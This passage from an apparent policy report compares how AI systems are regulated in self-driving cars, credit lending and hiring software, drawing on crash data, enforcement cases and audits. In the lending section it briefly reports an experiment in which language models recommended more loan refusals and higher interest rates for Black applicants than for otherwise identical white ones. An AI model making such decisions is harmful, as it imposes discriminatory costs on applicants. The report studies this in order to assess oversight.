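The order does not require companies to report mileage. In a letter to the agency, IIHS (2026) recommended requiring them to report monthly mileage by location for their whole fleets. Without this requirement, the public can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage voluntarily, and Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that publishes enough data to do so.

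### Waymo's figures

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five cities by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

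The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. For the any-injury figure, it also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that assumption, the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

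The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. It implies three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash. For example, a letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a news report that five Waymos blocked first responders during a shooting.

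Waymo chose the outcomes and methods for these comparisons, and its researchers wrote the main papers. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with the company on another study, which used insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that bodily injury claims in that study were 92% lower for Waymo than for the general driving population and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

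### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They read operators' reports on 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22% of the crashes met or might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

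Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on just two crashes.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. Human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's figures and 1.27 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to dense districts, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's injury rate was still 76% below the lower benchmark.

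Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside, so only people outside the car could be hurt. The fall in airbag deployments is more informative, since airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied.

A second independent study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), compared types of crash, which does not require mileage data. It used federal reports from every operator and found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common. These proportions can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, but they are consistent with the low crash rates found for Waymo.

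Both studies rely on reports from the companies under examination, and Waymo also supplied the mileage for the IIHS study. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. A language model that read the companies' descriptions identified only seven of them. The rear-end result above uses the contact data, so it avoids this problem. The IIHS researchers used the descriptions to judge who had struck whom, so they may have missed some crashes that Waymo's cars caused.

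### Federal findings on Tesla

Tesla sells two main driver-assistance products. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic, while Full Self-Driving also handles turns and traffic lights. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot that reviewed 956 crashes. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

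NHTSA's later investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), examined what Full Self-Driving does when glare, fog or dust obscures its cameras' view. It covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system had not detected the poor visibility or had not warned the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an updated warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine.

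NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The article also describes two other open federal inquiries into the system. One concerns Tesla's crash reporting, and the other, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), concerns violations such as driving through red lights.

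A jury has also held Tesla partly responsible for a death. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame to him and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

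The jury's split shows that a Level 2 label does not make the driver solely liable. But responsibility can be hard to assign before investigators have read the car's data. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (Straits Times, 2026) counted it among nearly 50 crashes involving Teslas and driver assistance that NHTSA had specially investigated since 2016. A month later, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, Associated Press, 2026). An incident database that recorded only the first reports would have attributed the death to AI.

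### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Waymo has a harm rate that outsiders have checked. No equivalent exists for Level 2 systems, and the federal crash counts cannot supply one.

The difference in reporting thresholds alone could reverse a comparison of the two systems. Of the 2,450 automated-driving incidents that Jang studied, 319 (13%) involved an evident injury or an airbag deployment. The Level 2 threshold is somewhat broader than that, because it includes any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, but a robotaxi fleet could still file several times as many reports as a Level 2 fleet with an identical safety record.

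Robotaxi companies are also more likely to know about their crashes, because they own the cars, which carry extensive sensors, and usually inspect them after a collision. Tesla depends partly on data sent from privately owned cars, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. NHTSA's visibility investigation found that limits in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting.

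NHTSA also lacked the mileage data it would need to calculate a crash rate. During a defect investigation in July 2026, its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

Tesla does publish safety statistics, and its executives have called Full Self-Driving ten times safer than a human driver. Senator Markey's office, relying largely on a Reuters investigation, lists several faults in the comparison:

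- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group.
- It compared its fairly new cars with an American fleet that is much older on average.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, compared with 30 seconds under the federal order.

All three choices make Tesla's system look safer, but a corrected figure could still show that it is safer than a human driver.

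Even with better records, the crash rates would not be fully comparable. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, while many owners use driver assistance mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile but happen at higher speeds. A Level 2 crash rate also measures the human and the software together, because the driver's alertness can determine whether even a small software error is corrected or leads to a fatal crash.

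Airbag deployments would be the best common measure. Companies must report them for both kinds of system, and police record them for ordinary cars. The measure also doesn't depend on how many people are in the vehicle. If Tesla's answer to NHTSA became public and reported city streets and motorways separately, researchers could compare the two systems in cities where both operate, such as Austin. They would still have to account for drivers who switch the software off when conditions are difficult.

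### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest case of a company relocating to avoid a driving permit, and it also involved a dispute over who is driving. On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving test cars without a Californian permit. It argued that the cars did not count as autonomous because a person at the wheel had to monitor them, as Tesla's customers did with Autopilot. The state disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars a week later. Uber trucked them to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the company.

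Uber's argument would fail under the current federal order, because NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its developer intends the finished version to drive itself, even when a safety operator is on board.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, concluded in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The board also found that the software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

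The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone during the trip. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing, Herzberg's impairment and her decision to cross where she did.

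Uber moved its testing to avoid stricter rules, and a federal body found that weak state oversight had contributed to the death. This is the strongest evidence from driving that AI harms concentrate where regulation is light. But a Californian permit would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. At the time, California required trained test drivers, insurance, and reports of crashes and of occasions when a human had to take over, but state officials did not test the software. California's rules would also have allowed Uber to cut its crews from two operators to one, as it did in late 2017.

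Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed limited testing there, so the state had not judged the company unfit. The permit rules might have helped indirectly, because Uber would have had to publish how often its operators took over, and a poor record could have led the state or the company to act sooner.

### Cruise and the power to suspend

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had the permits that Uber had tried to avoid. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

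The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not told officials about the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

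The permits did not prevent this injury, and the state had expanded Cruise's service less than two months earlier. Compulsory reporting also worked badly, because the company left out the most important fact, the dragging. California learned about it from another government agency, so having more than one regulator helped.

The permit let California take Cruise's driverless cars off its roads 22 days after the crash. NHTSA spent 17 months on the first stage of its visibility investigation, while Tesla could keep selling Full Self-Driving. Much of the difference comes from what each agency has to show. To force a recall, NHTSA has to establish a safety defect, often across millions of privately owned cars. California could suspend a permit if it considered one company's fleet an unreasonable risk or found that the company had misrepresented the fleet's safety.

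But a state can also act quickly without a permit system. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after Herzberg's death. California's permit had the advantage of giving officials grounds to act after an injury and a misleading account, before anyone had died.

### What Waymo would probably have done anyway

Waymo's record allows a rough test of California's permits because the company also operates in states that had no comparable permit system for most of the period. The figures below are averages of Waymo's published rates, weighted by the miles driven in each city.

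| | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 149.5 million | 0.76 | 4.82 | 84% |
| Arizona, Texas and Georgia | 121.8 million | 0.57 | 2.49 | 77% |

If the permits were the main reason for Waymo's safety, its advantage should be much smaller outside California. The gap is only seven points, and the difference in benchmarks could explain it. Waymo also opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before San Francisco, so it had built a driverless system before it needed California's permission to carry the public.

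The test would miss any benefit that spread from one state to another. A company that develops one driving system for every city may build it to satisfy the strictest regulator, in which case passengers in Phoenix benefit from California's rules. Waymo's managers also saw what happened to Uber and Cruise, and fear of a similar outcome may have made them more careful everywhere.

Cruise and Waymo operated in San Francisco under the same permit system, so the permits alone cannot explain Waymo's results. In 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had 38 crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought people would or might report to the police, while Waymo's had 16. The fleets drove different distances, and Cruise did not publish the detailed mileage needed to compare their crash rates. If Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile, California made robotaxis safer on average by suspending Cruise, even if the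 permits did not change how Waymo's cars drive.

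## Bank lending compared with online lenders

No American authority approves a credit model before a lender uses it to refuse someone a mortgage or set the interest rate. Banks still face heavier rules than most other lenders, because examiners inspect them regularly and can ask how their models work. Online lenders that take no deposits make many of the same loans with less supervision. Both must obey fair-lending law, so comparing them mainly tests what supervision adds to that law.

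### What supervisors ask of a bank

From 2011 until April 2026, the main federal guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. Supervisors expected a bank to list its models, have people other than the developers check each model's logic and data, and compare its predictions with outcomes. For a credit model, the last step meant checking whether borrowers defaulted about as often as predicted. A model can pass that check and still disadvantage a racial group, so the guidance protected a bank's finances more directly than it protected applicants.

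Federal bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they considered too new, and planned to ask the industry about both. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling.

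Questions about AI have become part of routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published AI questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). A separate framework from the OCC (2026) covers banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. But examiners may have fewer ways to act on the answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has objected to recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally.

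On the three checks, a bank's credit model used to fall between the heavily and lightly regulated groups. Supervisors could inspect the bank and expected it to test the model before launch, but no rule specifically required the bank to report the model's failures. The guidance on testing is now unenforceable, so bank models are closer to the lightly regulated group.

### Rules that also bind online lenders

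Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Keeping Fintech Fair*, a guide to the legal risks of online lending, identifies the two key federal laws on lending discrimination as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all types of credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Both laws apply whether or not the lender is a bank.

The credit act also requires a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse-action notice giving the specific reasons. A lender using a simple scorecard can look up which answers lowered the applicant's score the most, but a lender using a model that combines hundreds of variables has to run a further calculation to estimate which ones mattered. Applicants can use the notice to correct a mistake in their credit file, and it may give them their first hint of discrimination.

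| Rule | Bank | Non-bank online lender |
|---|---|---|
| Official approval of a credit model before use | No | No |
| Federal model-risk guidance | Yes, but unenforceable | No |
| Routine examinations | Yes | Depends on the product and the state |
| Fair-lending law | Yes | Yes |
| Specific reasons for a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory reports of model failures | No | No |

Regulators examine some online lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, can examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, and states license and inspect many others. Some online lenders issue their loans through a partner bank, and the bank's regulators can ask about the online lender's model.

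### Why non-bank lenders grew

Strict supervision of banks could push lending towards firms that escape it. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, measured this shift in the American mortgage market. The share of new mortgages made by shadow banks, their term for lenders that take no deposits, rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. It reached 75% among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves less creditworthy borrowers. Online lenders made about a quarter of all shadow-bank loans in 2015.

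Buchak and colleagues tested whether regulation had caused the shift by studying four burdens that fell on banks after the financial crisis: higher capital requirements, rules on the rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over past mortgage lending, and the closure of a lax supervisor whose banks moved to the OCC. Each burden affected banks in some counties more than in others, so the researchers compared changes in lending between more and less exposed counties. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally. Banks cut back in the more exposed counties and shadow banks partly filled the gap, with timing that matched the new burdens.

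Buchak and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how much regulation contributed to shadow banks' growth, which the county comparisons don't show. In the model, banks, online lenders and other shadow banks compete on cost, convenience and regulatory burden. They estimate that regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth and online technology for 30%. For a rise of 20 percentage points, that would be about 12 points from regulation and six from technology. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the finding that banks withdrew where regulatory burdens rose.

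The study shows that business moved from one group of lenders to another, but not that borrowers were harmed. It measured market shares and prices, not wrongful refusals or discrimination. A family that found a mortgage after its bank pulled out may have been better off. None of the four burdens concerned credit models, so the study gives no reason to think that shadow banks grew by escaping checks on AI.

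Online lenders charged interest rates 14 to 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. On a $250,000 loan, 15 basis points is about $375 a year. Buchak and colleagues think borrowers were paying for convenience, since online lenders gained customers despite the higher price.

### Mortgage rates for Black and Latino borrowers

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) looked directly for a harm in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* by comparing the interest rates that borrowers of different ethnic groups paid on American mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and from 2018 and 2019.

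Lenders may lawfully charge riskier borrowers more, so a gap in rates doesn't by itself show discrimination. Bartlett and colleagues therefore used loans on which the lender bears almost none of that risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee repayment for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. If a Black or Latino borrower pays a higher rate than another borrower in the same fee band, creditworthiness can't justify the difference. The study also covers loans that the Federal Housing Administration insures.

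Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers of equivalent risk, both on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and on government-insured loans, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They put the total cost at over $450 million a year. Online lenders had about the same gap as other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but a smaller gap on government-insured loans from 2009 to 2015 and on government-insured refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

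The working paper, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), was more favourable to online lenders. It found that their gap was 40% smaller than that of face-to-face lenders, and it found no discrimination in their decisions to approve or refuse loans. It also gave a larger total cost, $765 million a year. Minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home, or about $200 a year on a $250,000 loan, and 3.6 basis points more on refinancing.

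Even the more cautious published result contradicts the simple claim that lighter supervision leads to larger disparities. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021) reports a similar finding from researchers at Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. They found little or no gap in online lenders' terms after adjusting for loan size and the factors that set the guarantee fee.

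However, Bartlett and colleagues compared online lenders with all other lenders, many of which were not banks. Buchak and colleagues' figures for 2015 imply that banks made about half of all mortgages, online shadow banks an eighth and other shadow banks three-eighths. If so, more than 40% of the loans in the comparison group came from lenders outside bank supervision. The two groups also overlap in their use of technology. By the time of Bartlett and colleagues' working paper, 45% of the country's largest mortgage lenders offered applications online or through an app, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*.

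The mortgages were also unusually standardised. Banks and online lenders both have to meet Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's conditions, and usually run applications through the two companies' own software. This makes the pricing comparison fair, but it provides only weak evidence about what happens when a lightly supervised lender builds its own model to decide which applicants to reject.

Another objection is that borrowers can often pay a lender more upfront in return for a lower rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found that, on government-insured loans, differences in these payments offset the gap in interest rates between ethnic groups. If the same holds for the loans that Bartlett and colleagues studied, part of the measured gap reflects which deal borrowers chose or could afford.

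### Apple Card

The best-known complaint about a bank's algorithm came in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar experience. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, ran the card through a bank chartered in New York, so the state's financial regulator could demand its data.

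The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It used regression, a statistical method, to compare women and men with the same credit characteristics, and found similar outcomes for both. It found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. Goldman Sachs could explain its decision for every person who had complained to the department, usually by pointing to differences in credit scores, debts or payment history. In some couples, for example, only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

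That example also shows a weakness of the regression, which treats a shorter credit history as a legitimate reason for a lower credit limit, even if a woman's history is shorter because only her husband is on the mortgage. The regulator acknowledged that credit records reflect past discrimination even when a lender uses them lawfully. The report doesn't give the size of any remaining gap between women and men, so outsiders can't judge how small a difference the analysis could have detected.

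The regulator did find poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The law required Goldman Sachs to explain refusals but not the terms it granted, so a woman given a low limit had no legal right to an explanation. The bank also made cardholders wait six months to appeal, a rule it dropped within days of the complaints.

Supervision did not prevent every failure with the card. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) found that Goldman Sachs had broken federal law when handling customers' disputed transactions, because of widespread errors in its technology and internal processes. Supervised banks have also discriminated. Wells Fargo settled with the federal government in 2012 after investigators found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into expensive subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similarly qualified white borrowers.

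### Earnest

Earnest, an online student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, but denied breaking the law. The settlement, published as *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes Earnest's original model for student loan refinancing, a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand. One variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college, so a graduate with a good income and no missed payments could lose points because other students from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

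Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay. When staff rejected an application by hand, they picked the reasons from a menu that left out some of the model's variables. If the true reason was missing, they chose another. Software that later generated the reasons sometimes produced none, and an employee then had to guess why the model had rejected the applicant. The state alleged that the resulting adverse-action notices were inaccurate and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

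Enforcement came late, since Earnest had dropped the college variable in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement, and the immigration rule in June 2023. The settlement mainly affects future models. The company must list its models, test them for discrimination every year and adopt a written policy on model risk. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, adds that Earnest must report regularly on its compliance. These duties resemble what supervisors had expected of banks since 2011, but the settlement also makes fair-lending tests compulsory.

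Goldman Sachs had a programme for checking its model for discrimination before anyone complained, while Earnest allegedly ran no such tests. Supporters of the claim would expect this difference from supervision, and New York regularly examines its state-chartered banks for fair lending. But two cases can't establish a pattern, especially when one came to light through a viral complaint and the other through a state investigation. Bank guidance might also not have covered some of Earnest's alleged faults. The 2026 guidance doesn't count simple deterministic rules as models, so it probably wouldn't apply to an automatic rejection based on immigration status.

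### Newer data and models

Lenders hope that new kinds of data will let them approve people with little or no credit history. Goldman Sachs tried this after launching Apple Card. It offered a second assessment, based on past purchases of Apple devices, to some applicants it would otherwise have refused. Those approved this way got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The New York State Department of Financial Services found no violations, but the bank ended the trial because the data did not make its predictions more accurate.

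Making models more accurate can also require a choice between two ideas of fairness. Researchers studying one lending platform found that its model underestimated the credit risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Black borrowers would therefore tend to get slightly better terms than their group's repayment record implied, and women slightly worse ones. The researchers showed that adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors. But lenders are not allowed to use either in credit decisions, and the correction would make loans more expensive or harder to get for Black applicants.

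The finance researcher Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models from three leading companies real mortgage applications in which they had varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. The experiment does not show that any lender lets language models make these decisions. It does expose a weakness in the new bank guidance, which excludes generative AI, so a bank that wanted to use a language model this way would have to look elsewhere for instructions on testing it.

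### Disparate-impact rules since July 2026

Federal credit rules no longer include disparate impact, the doctrine that covers discrimination by neutral-looking policies. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from a consumer law group. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the test with effect from 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed.

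Supervision had changed before the rule took effect. The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in inspections and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The OCC had removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Direct evidence of intent is hard to find in a statistical model. For example, Earnest's college variable did not refer to race.

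Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and under state laws such as New Jersey's. The Supreme Court recognised these claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Because that act covers most home loans, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects on credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. Massachusetts could still bring much of its case against Earnest under its own consumer protection law, although it had also relied partly on the federal credit act. Courts may reject the CFPB's reading of that act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls the outcome unclear.

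The new rule applies equally to banks and online lenders, but it probably narrows the difference in oversight between them, because banks were more likely to have an examiner checking for disparate impact. The change may also let researchers test whether the doctrine reduced harm. They could compare personal loans in states that kept their own disparate-impact laws with loans in states that had none, before and after July 2026. If the federal doctrine had been protecting borrowers, racial gaps should grow more in the states without their own laws.

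The data for such a test are scarce. Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, which made Bartlett and colleagues' study possible, but Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race for other kinds of credit. Researchers can estimate race from surnames and addresses, though this works better for large groups than for individuals. They would also need each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the lender's decision and the repayment record. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office requires Earnest to keep all of these, but the company does not have to publish them.

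## Hiring software

An American lender must tell a rejected borrower why, but an employer can usually turn down a job applicant without giving a reason. The applicant rarely learns whether the employer used software in the decision and can't see how other applicants fared.

Hiring software is lightly regulated, even though the law on hiring discrimination is old and strict. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and later statutes added age and disability. But no authority tests screening software before employers use it, and nobody has to report its failures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) mostly waits for complaints. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports that the EEOC opened only about 150 cases a year on its own initiative between 2016 and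 2019. The agency has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact charges.

Relying on complaints works badly when people don't know they have something to complain about. This may also help explain why incident databases contain so few hiring cases.

### How screening tools sort applicants

The simplest tools reject anyone who doesn't meet a fixed requirement, such as holding a particular licence. Others score each application, for example by how closely it matches the job description, and the employer sets a cut-off or starts reading from the highest score. A language model can do either task from a written instruction.

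A ranking can eliminate applicants without anyone deciding to reject them. If a recruiter opens only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 800, the other 750 applicants have no chance of being hired. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, found no sign that any vendor sold a tool that completely replaced human judgment. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much influence a tool must have before the rules apply.

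### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that classify or recommend people for employment, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. The city's rules narrow this definition. A tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

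- relies solely on the tool's score, label or ranking;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose one employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on a test. The law covers the tool because its score has the largest weight. A second employer uses the same tool but gives the score and the test 40% each, so the law doesn't apply unless the score can overrule the other factors. The software and its errors may be the same in both cases. An employer could escape the law by changing a weight, which would be regulatory arbitrage if it did so to avoid the audit.

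An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The audit requirement resembles testing before launch, except that no authority has to approve the audit and the law sets no result that a tool must achieve. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

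### Calculating the impact ratio

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is about 0.67.

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
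|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.67 |

Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a standard known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would fail it. The standard is only a rough guide, because a low ratio may have a job-related explanation and a high one doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

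For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap in interview rates. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median. The ratio is 0.85, which passes. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, it interviews about 6% of one group and 4% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.66.

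Missing data can make the ratio almost meaningless. Suppose the employer in the table also had 200 applicants of unknown race. If all 200 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 100 out of 700, and the impact ratio would be 0.48. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.43.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this method to all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Among ratios for which the amount of missing data was known, 70% could have been below 0.8 if every applicant with missing data had belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

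Of the audits, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, so this doesn't mean that half of all comparisons failed. Some audits didn't use real applicants, and in some cases auditors generated scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool affects people. An employer may also post an audit based on pooled data from other employers that set different cut-offs.

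### Why an employer's silence is ambiguous

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers counted 18 posted audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits.

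These numbers don't give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many used a covered tool. If 20 of the 391 employers did, including the 18 that posted audits, the rate was 90%. If 200 did, it was 9%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to publish that decision. An employer with no audit on its website may use no screening software, may give its software too little weight for the law to apply, or may be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

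Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs. If its tools were biased, the law protected New York applicants but left applicants elsewhere at risk.

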